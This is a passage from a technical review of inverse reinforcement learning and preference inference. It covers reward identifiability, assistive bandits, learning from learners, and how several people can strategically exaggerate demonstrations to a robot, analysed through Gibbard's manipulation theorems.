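w(s) − γE[w(s′)] = w̃(s) − γ̃Ẽ[w̃(s′)]

can hold for every state and action only when w or w̃ is constant, then behaviour in both environments determines the reward up to an added constant. Most pairs of environments meet this condition if the person's actions have sufficiently varied effects. When the environments are nearly alike, however, small errors in the observed probabilities can cause large errors in the reward.

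Behaviour without noise doesn't reveal the scale of the reward. According to Cao and colleagues, Amin and Singh showed that observing perfect behaviour in suitably chosen environments determines a reward that depends only on the state, except for its scale and an added constant.

A deadline can replace a second environment, because people behave differently as time runs out. In one case that Cao and colleagues analyse, actions have no random effects, the person can remain in the starting state, and every other state is at most *d* steps away. The observer can then recover the reward up to a constant if the deadline is at least *d* + 1 steps away, the reward per step stays the same throughout, and the observer knows what each final state is worth. A work shift has a deadline of this kind, but the robot would have to watch many shifts to estimate how behaviour changes from one hour to the next.

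These results assume that the reward for an action in a given state is the same in both environments. That assumption can fail when the reward depends on what happens next. Suppose a market trader works in a town where it rains on half of all days, and their choices show that setting up the stall is worth 5 on average. It might be worth 5 in any weather, or 20 on dry days and −10 on wet ones. In a town where it rains on 80 per cent of days, setting up the stall would still be worth 5 in the first case, but an average of −4 in the second. A robot that had inferred the first reward when the second was true would keep setting up the stall at a loss.

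Skalse and colleagues prove that such errors can be arbitrarily large. If rewards can depend on the next state, a reward function that fits the behaviour perfectly in one environment can assign any expected value to any action whose effects differ in another environment. Observing many people in the same town would not solve this.

### Preferences and irrationality

So far, we have assumed that the robot knows roughly how a person's preferences lead to behaviour. Without this knowledge, it cannot even be sure which of two options the person prefers. In the noisy-choice formula, changing the sign of both λ and the rewards leaves every probability the same. A person with rewards of 0.6, 0.4 and 0 and λ = 5 therefore has the same choice probabilities as one with rewards of −0.6, −0.4 and 0 and λ = −5. Both usually pick the first option, even though the second person likes it least.

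Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that any reward can explain any behaviour, given the right *planner*. A planner is whatever turns a person's reward into behaviour, including all biases and mistakes. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour. Observing the person in more environments does not narrow down the reward, because the planner can specify their behaviour there too.

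A natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes both the reward and the planner. They show that several absurd explanations are almost as short as any explanation can be:

- The person wants nothing and follows a fixed routine.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
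- The person wants to avoid doing exactly what they do, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these explanations adds only a few lines to a program that already produces the behaviour. Every other explanation must also produce the behaviour, so none can be much shorter than these. The true explanation also has a counterpart of almost the same length that reverses both the wants and the planner.

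Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the true explanation is considerably longer than the absurd ones. It has to specify, for instance, how much an irrelevant number affects what someone will pay, and why this *anchoring bias* seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. They present this as a conjecture.

One objection to the conjecture is that a true explanation can be long and still be the shortest way to generate the behaviour, since any program that reproduces what a person does may have to model their wants and biases. Reasoning like the conjecture's would also count against physics, because one could replace the laws of nature with a list of everything that happens. But even if the true explanation is the shortest, its mirror image is only slightly longer, and such a small difference is a poor basis for deciding what somebody wants.

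*Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) argues that an algorithm needs some assumptions it cannot get from behaviour, such as that people are at least weakly rational or that anchoring is a bias. Armstrong rejects the conclusion that this makes it impossible to learn what people want. In his optimistic scenario, a few labelled examples let an algorithm make sense of psychology papers and fiction, and it learns the rest from those. In his pessimistic scenario, biases and preferences are too entangled for a few examples to separate them. Anchoring, for example, is formally very similar to a taste. He does not say which scenario is more likely.

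The noisy-choice formula with a positive λ is already an assumption of this kind. Paid work makes it plausible to also assume that people prefer higher pay to lower pay, all else being equal. If pay varies with what a worker does and the robot can see the pay, this assumption settles the direction of the worker's preferences and lets the robot express them in money. The robot still can't tell how one worker's preferences compare with another's, because the same sum may matter more to one of them.

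### One person or several

Abbeel and Ng's algorithm showed that a robot serving one person in a familiar setting can do well without the exact reward. For example, if the person always picks the first of three options, those choices give the robot all the information it needs to choose for them.

Now suppose the robot chooses one option for two colleagues, Cara and Dan, and aims for the highest total reward:

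| Option | Cara | Dan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Second | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Third | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

If both always choose perfectly, Cara picks the first option and Dan picks the third. Neither picks the second, which has the highest total reward. They would behave the same way if Cara cared only about the first option and Dan only about the third, with rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, 0, 1. The second option would then have a total reward of 0 and be the worst choice the robot could make.

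In their July 2020 paper, Fickinger and colleagues examined how this affects a robot's performance over time. They used a multi-armed bandit, a problem that involves choosing repeatedly from a fixed set of options called arms. Each person knows what every arm is worth to them. In each round, the robot either lets a person choose or makes the choice itself. It sees which arm a person picks but not the reward. Under an *explore-then-commit* strategy, the robot watches people choose for a fixed number of rounds and repeats one arm after that. Regret is the total welfare lost compared with always using the best arm.

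Two theorems cover the limit in which people choose perfectly. With one person, regret is zero, because the person picks the best arm from the start and the robot copies it. With several people, regret for some rewards grows at least in proportion to the number of rounds.

With Cara and Dan, for example, a robot that settles on the first or third option loses 0.2 of total reward in every round if the rewards are those in the table, or 200 over 1,000 rounds. If it settles on the second option and the all-or-nothing rewards are the true ones, it loses 1 in every round. Choosing at random does not solve the problem, because the best the robot can do is pick the second option with probability 1/6, which gives an expected loss of 1/6 per round in both cases. A longer exploration phase would not help either, since both people would keep making the same choices.

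If Cara and Dan make mistakes with λ = 5, the robot can find the compromise only if it analyses their choices separately. When their choices are combined, the first and third options each receive 37 per cent and the second receives 26 per cent. A robot that chose the most popular option, or fitted a single reward to the combined data, would still reject the second. A robot that calculates each person's reward differences and then adds them finds that the second option leads by 0.2. The standard error of that lead is roughly 0.12 with 100 choices from each person and about 0.04 with 1,000.

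This calculation also depends on how λ differs between the two people. Suppose Dan's true rewards are 0, 2 and 3 and his λ is 1. He makes the same choices as before, but the totals are now 0.6, 2.4 and 3, so the third option is best. If λ is the same for everyone, the robot does not need its exact value, because all the differences are wrong by the same factor and the order of the totals is still correct. If λ varies between people in ways the robot does not know about, the robot will give too much weight to those who choose carefully.

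Fickinger and colleagues assume that each person's rewards add up to 1, which is a way of giving people equal weight, but we still need to know λ. Rewards of about 0.47, 0.37 and 0.17 also add up to 1, and with λ = 10 they produce the same choices as Cara's. Persuading people to reveal their full ranking of the options would narrow the possibilities, but a ranking doesn't show how much better one option is than the next.

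### Demonstrators who never find the best way

Real workers often miss the best way to do a job, and their mistakes may not follow the noisy-choice formula. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) ask what one can prove without assuming that formula or any perfect worker. Their demonstrators share one true reward but differ in skill.

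The method requires an upper limit ε on how far each demonstrator's return falls short of the best possible. The rewards under which a demonstrator stays within that limit form their *feasible reward set*, and the method keeps only the rewards that belong to everyone's set. If the limits are correct, adding a demonstrator never removes the true reward and may rule out false ones.

A newcomer helps most by trying combinations of state and action that earlier demonstrators haven't. Suppose earlier demonstrators covered 200 combinations and the newcomer spends 20 per cent of their time on others. Kim and colleagues prove that the set is certain to shrink if the newcomer's ε is below 0.2/200, or 0.001. This limit is so small partly because they scale the rewards of all combinations to add up to 1, which makes each reward small.

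They also give two conditions under which the remaining rewards agree closely with optimal behaviour. One is that some mixture of the demonstrators' behaviour comes close to the optimum and their limits are small. The other is that for each seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator's limit rules it out, which is possible even if every demonstrator performs poorly. This can happen when people are good at different parts of a job, since each person's performance excludes different mistakes about what the job is for.

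They tested the second case on a 20 by 20 grid with 20 portals that could serve as shortcuts. Each demonstrator knew how to use one portal and ignored the rest. To score an inferred reward, the researchers calculated how far truly optimal behaviour fell short of the best possible under it, so that lower is better:

| Method | One demonstrator | Twenty demonstrators |
|---|---|---|
| Feasible reward sets | 0.389 | 0.043 |
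| Maximum-entropy IRL | 0.564 | 0.550 |

Maximum-entropy IRL tends to give high rewards to whatever people do often. Nineteen of the twenty demonstrators ignored any given portal, so this method treated a shared gap in their knowledge as a preference. Kim and colleagues found a similar pattern when they trained a small language model on arithmetic problems from demonstrators who each knew how to use one of five tools. The reward learned from feasible sets ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 32 per cent for maximum-entropy IRL.

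The main weakness is that somebody has to supply the limits. If nobody knows them, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous values and tightening them while checking the results. This approach is still open to Armstrong and Mindermann's argument, because a limit on how badly people perform is itself an assumption about their rationality. A reward that is the same everywhere also satisfies every limit, so the method needs a rule for choosing among the rewards that remain. Kim and colleagues pick one under which the demonstrators outperform a deliberately poor policy by the largest margin. They report that Lazzati and Metelli proposed in 2025 to select a reward at the centre of the set instead.

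The guarantees also require everyone to have the same reward, but Cara's and Dan's differ. If both choose perfectly and the robot keeps only the rewards that fit both of them, the first and third options must tie for the highest reward, so the second can never be strictly better, even though it has the highest total. Keeping a separate set of rewards for each person avoids this mistake, but those sets include both the rewards in the table and the all-or-nothing rewards, so the robot still cannot tell whether the second option is the best or the worst.

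## People who discover their preferences while they work

The people in the earlier examples knew what each option was worth to them, but people often find this out only by doing the work. Suppose Eva is new to taxi driving and works each evening from either the airport or the station. She values a good evening at 1 and a bad one at 0. Her evenings would be good 80 per cent of the time at the airport and 40 per cent at the station, but she doesn't know either figure. A dispatch system records where she works but not how the evening went.

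Eva may go to the station tonight because she likes it there, because she is trying it out, or because she had a bad evening at the airport yesterday. In all three cases, a system that assumes she already knows her preferences will treat her choice as a sign that she likes the station.

Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, separate three problems. Eva's own problem is a standard multi-armed bandit, in which she learns what each option is worth only from the random rewards it gives her. In the *inverse bandit*, an observer sees only her choices and tries to infer the rewards. In the *assistive bandit*, a robot also acts, and each round has three steps:

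1. The person suggests an option.
2. The robot chooses an option, which may be a different one.
3. The person sees the reward from the robot's choice, and the robot does not.

As in the 2016 game, the person and the robot share a goal.

### Following the most frequent suggestion

Helping someone who already knows what they want is fairly easy. Suppose Eva knows that she prefers the airport but suggests the station by mistake on 30 per cent of evenings. The dispatcher can send her wherever she has suggested most often. The station may lead for a while by chance, but Chan and colleagues show that the probability of this after *t* evenings is at most exp(−t(√0.7 − √0.3)²), which shrinks exponentially. Adding up the expected losses over all evenings gives a total of at most

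0.4 / (√0.7 − √0.3)² ≈ 4.8,

however long she drives. On her own, she would lose that much every 40 evenings.

When a person is still learning what they prefer, total loss has no fixed limit. In a standard bandit, even the best method's total loss grows at least logarithmically with the number of rounds, because the method has to keep checking the options that look worse. An assistive bandit is at least as hard, since the robot never knows more about the rewards than the person does.

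The rule that worked for an expert can also fail badly. Suppose Eva knows that the station gives a good evening 40 per cent of the time, and she is a *greedy* learner, who always suggests the option with the best record so far. She tries the airport first. With probability 0.2 the evening goes badly, and she suggests the station next. Each option now has one suggestion, and if the dispatcher breaks ties in favour of the latest one, it sends her to the station. She learns nothing about the airport there, so she suggests the station again and its lead grows. She never goes back to the airport, and she loses 0.4 per evening from then on. Chan and colleagues prove that this can happen whenever one option's value is known and the other's is not. Once the person and the robot both choose the known option in the same round, they keep choosing it forever.

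The robot can avoid this trap by sending Eva to each place on scheduled test evenings, which become rarer but never stop. On other evenings, it follows her most frequent suggestion. The tests eventually make her records accurate. If she suggests the option with the best record more often than any other, the airport will eventually become her most frequent suggestion. Since tests take up a shrinking share of evenings, her average loss per evening falls to zero, a property known as *consistency*. The proof holds even if Eva makes random mistakes, but it doesn't guarantee how quickly the losses fall.

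### Win-stay-lose-shift

Some people follow a simpler habit: they stay with an option after a good result and switch after a bad one. Under this *win-stay-lose-shift* strategy, Eva leaves the airport after 20 per cent of her evenings there and leaves the station after 60 per cent. Let *p* be the share of evenings she spends at the airport. In the long run she must switch equally often in each direction, so

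0.2p = 0.6(1 − p), which gives p = 0.75.

She therefore spends a quarter of her evenings at the worse place and loses an average of 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 per evening. She never improves, because she remembers only the last result.

Eva can do as well as an ideal learner if the dispatcher knows her habit. After an evening at the airport, she suggests it again if the evening went well and suggests the station if it went badly. The dispatcher can therefore infer each reward from her next suggestion, keep the full record that she does not, and apply the best known bandit method to it. It may send her to the airport on an evening when she suggests the station, because it treats her suggestions as reports on the previous evening.

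A more skilled learner can be harder to help. Someone who has learned from a hundred evenings that the airport is better will sensibly suggest it again after one bad night, but the dispatcher can't tell from that suggestion that the night was bad. So a person can do well alone while their choices reveal little. Chan and colleagues show that if a robot choosing among N options is to be wrong with probability at most *f*, the person's choices must carry at least (1 − f) log₂ N − 1 bits of information about which option is best. With four options and a 5 per cent error rate, that is 0.9 bits.

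Eva's habit would also help an observer who can only watch. After watching her work alone for 1,000 evenings, the observer could calculate that she stayed after about 80 per cent of her evenings at the airport and 40 per cent of those at the station. These are the true success rates, and the estimates would typically be off by about 0.015 and 0.03. An observer who instead applied the noisy-choice formula with λ = 5 to her 75:25 split would infer a difference of 0.22 between the two success rates, when the true difference is 0.4.

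### What happens when the robot assumes the wrong strategy

Chan and colleagues tested these ideas in simulations with four options and 50 rounds. Each option gave a reward of 1 with a fixed probability, drawn at random between 0 and 1. They trained a neural network to assist each of several simulated people, and then paired each network with people it had not trained for. The simulated learners used five strategies:

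- *ε-greedy* picks the option with the best record 90 per cent of the time and otherwise picks at random.
- *Win-stay-lose-shift* works as described above.
- *Thompson sampling* picks each option with the probability that it is the best one, given the results so far.
- *Upper credible limit* favours options that could still turn out to be very good, with some noise, and serves as a model of how people behave in bandit problems.
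- The *Gittins index* is the optimal strategy for an endless bandit in which later rewards count for less.

They also simulated an expert, who knew the best option and chose it 90 per cent of the time. The table shows how much total reward over 50 rounds the robot added, depending on whom it had trained to assist:

| Person's actual strategy | Robot trained for that strategy | Robot trained for an expert | Robot trained for ε-greedy |
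|---|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | +2.13 | −3.95 | +2.13 |
| Win-stay-lose-shift | +3.75 | −1.97 | +0.94 |
| Thompson sampling | +0.60 | −0.19 | +0.33 |
| Upper credible limit | +2.43 | +1.28 | +1.76 |
| Gittins index | −0.71 | −1.50 | −1.09 |

When the robot treated the learners as experts, four of the five did worse than with no robot. With the right model, the robot helped everyone except the person using the Gittins index, who was already close to optimal and did worse with help. Chan and colleagues attribute that loss to imperfect training. The win-stay-lose-shift person gained the most, ending with a total regret of 3.5, compared with 3.2 for the best unassisted learner. Strategies whose early choices revealed more about the best option tended to have lower regret with assistance (a correlation of −0.82).

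Training a robot on the wrong model of how a person learns could also do harm. The robot trained for the Gittins index left the win-stay-lose-shift person 2.21 worse off. The robot trained for ε-greedy was safer, since it helped all four learners who had room to improve. It may be a reasonable default when nobody knows how a person learns, although the evidence is one set of simulations with no real people.

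Assuming that the person is an expert distorts the robot's inferences as well as its assistance. In a separate test, the robot observed five choices and estimated the four success rates. When it correctly modeled the person as ε-greedy, the probability density it assigned to the true rates rose to about 1.6 times its starting value. When it assumed the person was an expert, the density fell to about 0.8 times its starting value, so the robot would have estimated the rates better by ignoring the choices.

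In the main version of the game, a suggestion has no effect of its own, so it resembles a staged demonstration. Chan and colleagues also tried a version closer to real work, in which the robot either acts or lets the person act, and the person's choice takes effect. The trained robot first tried the options evenly to give the person experience, then let the person choose for a while, and finally repeated whatever seemed best. A robot trained for an expert skipped the first stage. Win-stay-lose-shift was also less attractive in this version, because the robot could learn about a bad result only by letting the person act on it.

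### How trial and error reveals the size of a preference

If someone always picks the best option, an observer can't tell how much worse the others are, but the time a learner takes to give up on an option may reveal this. In *Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator*, Guo, Agrawal and colleagues (2021) worked out when an observer can use that information.

One of their demonstrators uses *successive elimination*. It tries all the remaining options in turn and drops one when its average reward falls too far behind the leader's. The required shortfall is

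2√(2 ln T / n),

where T is the planned number of rounds and *n* is the number of times it has tried each remaining option. The shortfall is large at first, when averages are unreliable, and shrinks as evidence builds up. An observer who knows this rule sees when the demonstrator drops an option and can infer that the difference in average reward had just reached the threshold. With 10,000 rounds, an option dropped after 460 tries is about 0.4 worse than the best, and one dropped after 1,840 tries is about 0.2 worse.

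The observer needs to know the rule but not every constant in it. If the factor in front of the square root is unknown, the observer can still tell when one option falls twice as far short as another. That is enough to rank compromises for one person, but a robot that has to add up several people's rewards faces the same difficulty as with an unknown λ.

Guo and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for every demonstrator and every method of inference. If the demonstrator tries an inferior option *n* times on average, the error in estimating its reward can't in general shrink faster than 1/√n. Even an observer who saw the rewards couldn't do better. Guo and colleagues' estimators come within a logarithmic factor of this limit.

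The observer's estimates become more accurate as the demonstrator tries inferior options, but each try loses the demonstrator some reward. With two options that differ in value by Δ, the observer's error is roughly √(Δ/regret), where regret is the total reward lost, so halving the error takes four times as much regret. Over T rounds, an efficient learner tries inferior options only about ln T times. Going from a thousand rounds to a million doubles ln T and reduces the error by only about 30 per cent.

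Exploration does not always help the observer. Someone might try the options at random for a fixed trial period and then settle on the one with the best record. Their average loss still falls to zero if the trial period is a small enough share of the total. But their choices during the trial don't depend on the rewards, and their final choice shows only which option did best.

*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) shows that this is a general problem. If the observer knows only that the learner's average loss falls to zero, it can hope to identify only the learner's preferred option. The proof uses a learner who happens to pick the best option from the start and never tries another, and so reveals no more than a person who chooses perfectly. A robot can still easily act well for such a learner by copying the learner's previous choice. If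 rewards lie between 0 and 1, the robot loses at most 1 more in total than the learner does.

They get a better result for a learner who follows the noisy-choice formula using their current estimates of the rewards, provided those estimates approach the truth. An observer who knows λ can then recover all the differences, as with a noisy expert. But this learner never stops making mistakes. With λ = 5, Eva would still go to the station on about 12 per cent of evenings after learning everything about it, which would lower her average reward by about 0.05 per evening. As with Guo's demonstrators, the observer learns from choices that give the person less reward.

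### Learners who improve at longer tasks

In a bandit, today's choice doesn't affect tomorrow's options. Jacq, Geist and colleagues (2019), in *Learning from a Learner*, study tasks with many steps, in which the observer sees a learner's behaviour improve from one stage to the next. They assume that the learner's new policy π₂ favours actions that would have worked well under the old policy π₁:

π₂(a|s) ∝ exp(Q₁(s, a)/α).

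Here Q₁(s, a) is the value of taking action *a* in state *s* and then continuing with the old policy, including a small bonus for varied behaviour. The number α sets how gradual the change is. If the observer knows α, both policies and how the environment works, it can calculate a reward that explains the improvement:

r(s, a) = α ln π₂(a|s) + αγ E[D(s′)],

where D(s′) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two policies differ in the next state. This matches the true reward except for potential-based shaping, so watching someone improve leaves the same ambiguity as watching a noisy expert. The advantage is that the learner can be far from expert. On a small grid, a learner moved from random behaviour to a score of 0.72, and an observer who knew both policies exactly then achieved 5.68, the highest possible score.

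Real observers see actions and have to estimate the policies behind them. Jacq and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots, using a scale on which the learner's first observed policy scored 0 and its last scored 1. Observers trained on the inferred rewards scored between 1.40 and 1.54 on three of the robots, outperforming the learners they had watched. On the fourth, a one-legged hopper, the observer scored −0.99. The researchers suggest that the observer mistook lying on the ground for a goal because the hopper fell over so often early in training.

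People do not improve at every stage, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from a Gradient-based Learner* (Ramponi, Drappo and Restelli, 2020) does not assume that they do. It assumes that the learner adjusts its behaviour in the direction that increases its return fastest, though too large a step can still reduce the return. The method found a useful reward for the hopper and recovered the rewards of four kinds of learner on a grid, including some that did not follow the assumed rule. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Non-Stationary Learning Agents* (2024) also infers rewards from a learner's trajectories, but it assumes that the adjustments are small and that the observer knows how quickly the learner makes them, which a robot is unlikely to know about a person.

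### Beliefs that may be wrong

After three bad evenings in a row at the airport, Eva may believe that the station suits her better. Her choices then reflect that belief, even though she would enjoy the airport more in the long run. In *Learning from a Bandit Learner*, Petriconi, Menet and Vernade (2026) argue that an observer without further information can recover only what the learner currently believes about the rewards. Their method applies to learners who choose at random in proportion to how promising each option looks, as in Thompson sampling or a similar method.

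The observer first estimates the probability of each choice at a given moment. If it knows the learner's initial uncertainty and how much the rewards vary, it can work out how uncertain the learner is about each option from the number of times the learner has tried it. It then calculates what difference in believed rewards would produce those probabilities. Suppose two options each have an uncertainty (standard deviation) of 0.1. Under one of the rules that Petriconi and colleagues consider, choice probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent imply that the learner believes the first option is better by about 0.10, and probabilities of 99 and 1 per cent imply a difference of about 0.47.

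The estimate becomes more sensitive to small errors as the learner settles on a favourite. If the observer's probability is wrong by half a percentage point, the inferred difference changes by about 0.003 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. Petriconi and colleagues therefore use only rounds in which the learner is still exploring, and an efficient learner has few of these. The observer also needs a good estimate of the probabilities at each stage, which is hard to get because Eva makes only one choice per evening and her beliefs change after each one.

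Seeing the rewards as well as the choices would help the robot tell bad luck from dislike. This could happen in paid work, where a dispatcher may know what a driver earned each evening. *Risk-Averse Biased Human Policies in Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit Settings* (Koller, Patten and Vincze, 2021) extends the assistive bandit to rewards that the robot can observe, and uses them to correct for people's aversion to risk. It is less clear whether the robot should correct for it. A driver who prefers a steady 50 an evening to an even chance of 0 or 110 may be making a mistake, or she may need a reliable income to pay the rent.

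## Several people with conflicting preferences and the incentive to mislead

Cara values three options at 0.6, 0.4 and 0, and Dan values them at 0, 0.4 and 0.6. A robot that knows they both have λ = 5 can identify the second option as the compromise, but only if they choose honestly.

Dan would normally pick the third option about 70 per cent of the time and the second about 26 per cent. Suppose he finds out how the robot works and picks the third option 98.7 per cent of the time, dividing the rest equally between the other two. The robot now infers that his rewards are 0, 0 and 1. The totals become 0.6, 0.4 and 1, so the robot chooses the third option. Dan gets 0.6 instead of 0.4, and Cara gets nothing. Cara can exaggerate in the same way, and if they both do it, the first and third options tie and the robot tosses a coin:

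| | Cara is honest | Cara exaggerates |
|---|---|---|
| Dan is honest | Second option: 0.4 each | First option: Cara 0.6, Dan 0 |
| Dan exaggerates | Third option: Cara 0, Dan 0.6 | Coin toss: 0.3 each on average |

Dan gets more by exaggerating than by being honest, whatever Cara does, and the same is true for Cara. But if they both exaggerate, each gets less than if both had been honest.

In the 2016 game, a person who misled the robot would only hurt themselves, because both players received the same reward. Here the robot maximises the sum of two people's rewards, while Dan cares only about his own. Fickinger and colleagues call the general version, with N people, *multi-principal apprenticeship learning*. The robot could maximise the reward of whoever is worst off instead of the sum.

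### What Gibbard proved

Economists have long known that voters can gain by misrepresenting what they want. Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, proved that every significant voting system that doesn't involve chance has this problem. He did this by studying *game forms*, which are rules that determine the outcome of each combination of players' actions, without specifying how much anyone likes the outcomes. In an election the actions are ballots, but a game form can have any kind of action.

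The 1973 theorem applies to game forms with at least three possible outcomes. If every player has a dominant strategy whatever their preferences, then one player is a dictator, meaning that for every possible outcome, this player has an action that guarantees it.

Tossing a coin offers some relief, but not much. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, considered systems in which people rank the options and the rankings determine the probability of each one. He defined two simple types:

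- A *unilateral* system lets only one person affect the result.
- A *duple* system always chooses between the same two options, whatever people say.

He proved that any system in which nobody can gain by lying is a *probability mixture* of these types. In other words, it works as if it first drew one unilateral or duple system at random, with fixed probabilities, and then used that system. Gibbard (1978), in *Straightforwardness of Game Forms with Lotteries as Outcomes*, extended the result from rankings to any finite set of actions. If g gives the probabilities of the outcomes for each combination of actions *s*, and every player always has a dominant strategy, then

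g(s) = a₁g₁(s) + … + aₘgₘ(s),

where the weights a₁, …, aₘ are positive and add up to 1, and each gⱼ is unilateral or duple.

Ties require one qualification to the equation. Suppose a dictator always gets their favourite option, and a deputy chooses whenever the dictator likes several options equally. Neither can gain by lying, yet the deputy sometimes affects the outcome, so the system is not unilateral. But declaring a tie is a dominant strategy for the dictator only if the tie is exact. The 1978 theorem covers *versatile* strategies, which remain dominant when the person's preferences change a little in any direction. If the dictator uses only versatile strategies, the deputy never gets to choose.

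Gibbard's examples show that the permitted systems are unattractive. One draws a ballot at random and follows that person's first choice. For Cara and Dan, this gives a total reward of 0.6 and never selects the second option. Another draws two options at random and holds a majority vote between them. Cara and Dan disagree about every pair, so if a coin toss breaks ties, each option wins a third of the time and the average total reward is 0.67. A robot that knew their rewards would achieve a total of 0.8.

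The second system can also pick something that everyone dislikes, if both of the options it draws are bad. Preventing this rules out any compromise that is nobody's favourite. Gibbard showed that if there are at least three options and the system never picks one that everybody ranks below some other option, it must pick a person at random and choose that person's favourite.

### A demonstration as a ballot

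A robot that learns from staged demonstrations fits Gibbard's definition of a game form. When β = 0, the direct reward drops out of a person's objective, and person *i* chooses τᵢ to maximise

E[Rᵢ(g(τᵢ, τ₋ᵢ))],

where τ₋ᵢ stands for everyone else's demonstrations and g is the robot's rule for turning demonstrations into behaviour. With finitely many states, actions and time steps, there are finitely many trajectories. Each demonstration works like a ballot, and the robot's later trajectory is the result of the election. It makes no difference whether g contains an IRL algorithm, a neural network or a list of instructions. Fickinger and colleagues conclude that a straightforward rule must be a mixture of rules that let one person decide and rules that allow only two trajectories.

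This is true when the robot makes a single choice among three or more options, as with Cara and Dan. In longer tasks, the conclusion needs another assumption. For example, three housemates might each demonstrate how to paint a wall and then a door, choosing blue or white for each, and the robot follows the majority on each. If a person's reward is the value they put on the wall's colour plus the value they put on the door's, their best strategy is to show their favourite colour for each, whatever the others do. The rule is therefore straightforward, even though nobody is a dictator and there are four possible results.

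Gibbard's theorems allow this because they apply only when people are free to rank the four results in any way. Someone who cares only that the wall and the door match has no dominant strategy, since the best colour to show for the wall depends on which colour will win for the door. A reward attached to states and actions can express this preference only if the robot's description of the state at the door includes the colour of the wall. The theorems therefore apply in full when the value of one step can depend on what came before. But when a task splits into separate yes-or-no choices whose rewards add up, a straightforward rule can give everyone some influence.

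Economists usually get around Gibbard's result by assuming that people have only certain kinds of preferences, or by using money. For example, the thermostat that used the middle request was safe from manipulation because everyone liked the room less the further it was from their favourite temperature. Fickinger and colleagues doubt that preferences over real tasks are this simple, since a person may like several very different ways of doing a job.

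The *Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism* charges each person for what their presence takes from the others. Without Dan, the robot would pick the first option and Cara would get 0.6. If both are honest, she gets 0.4, so Dan pays 0.2 and keeps 0.2 of his reward. If he exaggerates and gets the third option, Cara gets 0, so he pays 0.6 and keeps nothing. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, 2026) describes attempts to use such payments when training AI systems on feedback from several people. The payments require rewards to be measurable in money, and Fickinger and colleagues assume that no money changes hands. Their solution relies on what people lose by distorting real work, and people lose nothing that way when β = 0.

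### Misleading a robot that matches feature counts

People might still be honest if a useful lie were too hard to find. Fickinger and colleagues tested this hope on maximum-entropy IRL, which matches expected feature counts to the observed ones. If the robot combines everyone's demonstrations into one set of data, the observed counts are simply the average:

E[φ(τ)] = (1/N) Σ φ(τᵢ).

Someone who wants the counts to come out at *f* can solve this equation for their own demonstration:

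φ(τᵢ) = N·f − Σ φ(τⱼ), summed over everyone else *j*.

Suppose two people share a robot that averages their demonstrations, and the only feature is the number of flower beds it waters. One person shows 2 and the other wants 6. If both demonstrate honestly, the average is 4. To raise it to 6, the second person should show 2 × 6 − 2 = 10. The office worker who wrote 27 on the slip to get 21 degrees used the same formula.

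The more people there are, the more one person has to exaggerate to get the average they want. If nine people show 2 and a tenth wants 6, the tenth has to show 60 − 18 = 42. If there are only 10 beds, the tenth person can show at most 10, which raises the average to 2.8, compared with 2.4 if they honestly show 6. Such limits also determine who wins when several people exaggerate. Suppose there are two people and 10 beds, and the first person wants 2. If the second shows 10, the first would need to show −6 but cannot go below 0. The average is then 5, which is closer to what the second person wants. The first person loses because their preferred number is nearer the end of the scale, which leaves them less room to exaggerate.

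Most tasks have several features, and a person can't choose the counts directly, since they depend on where the person can go in the time available. Fickinger and colleagues therefore search over *occupancies*. Let ρₜ(s, a) be the probability that the person is in state *s* at time *t* and takes action *a*. They solve

minimise ‖Σ ρₜ(s, a)φ(s) − (N·f − Σ φ(τⱼ))‖²,

where the first sum runs over all times, states and actions, and *f* is the feature counts the robot would have if it served only this person. The occupancies cannot be negative and must obey two constraints:

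Σₐ ρ₀(s, a) = μ₀(s),

Σₐ ρₜ₊₁(s′, a) = Σₛ,ₐ P(s′ | s, a)ρₜ(s, a).

The first constraint requires the person to start in each state with the probability that the task assigns it, μ₀. The second requires the probability of being in a state to equal the probability of arriving there from the previous step. Together they prevent the solver from proposing a demonstration that jumps across the map.

This is a least-squares problem with linear constraints, which computers can solve in *polynomial time*, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. When N = 1, the target is *f*, the person's own ideal, and the penalty is the same as in the rule Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used for instructive demonstrations. The calculation for misleading a robot differs from the one for teaching it only in the target.

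### How good the computed lies are

The two 2020 papers describe this calculation differently. In July, Fickinger and colleagues wrote that their solver creates misleading trajectories "heuristically" and finds an approximate best response. In December, they claimed that a person's best response can be computed in polynomial time. The July description fits the calculation better, for three reasons.

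The solver minimises a distance between feature counts rather than the reward the person loses. Suppose the target is 6 of one feature and 4 of another, and the person cares only about the first. The solver picks a demonstration with counts of 4 and 4 over one with 6 and 0 because it is closer to the target, even though the second would serve the person better.

An occupancy can also mix several trajectories. If the only available routes have counts of 0 and 20 and the target is 10, the solver gives each route a probability of one half. This matches the target perfectly on average, but any single demonstration would miss it by 10. Finding the single trajectory that comes closest can be much harder. In some tasks it amounts to choosing numbers from a list that add up to a given total, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for that problem in general.

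Finally, the robot in the July version infers a reward from the combined data and follows the best policy for that reward instead of reproducing the average counts, so its own counts may be quite different.

None of this makes the robot safe, because a manipulator needs a lie that pays, even if a better one exists. The July paper tested the solver on a grid of 5 by 6 squares with three features and 40 time steps. The solver also counted the reward from the demonstration itself, so the person had something to lose by lying. The second of two people had weights of 0.9, 1 and 0 on the three features. Fickinger and colleagues computed this person's response to two different partners:

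| Partner's weights | Best response found for the second person |
|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | The honest trajectory |
| 0, 0, 1 | A different trajectory |

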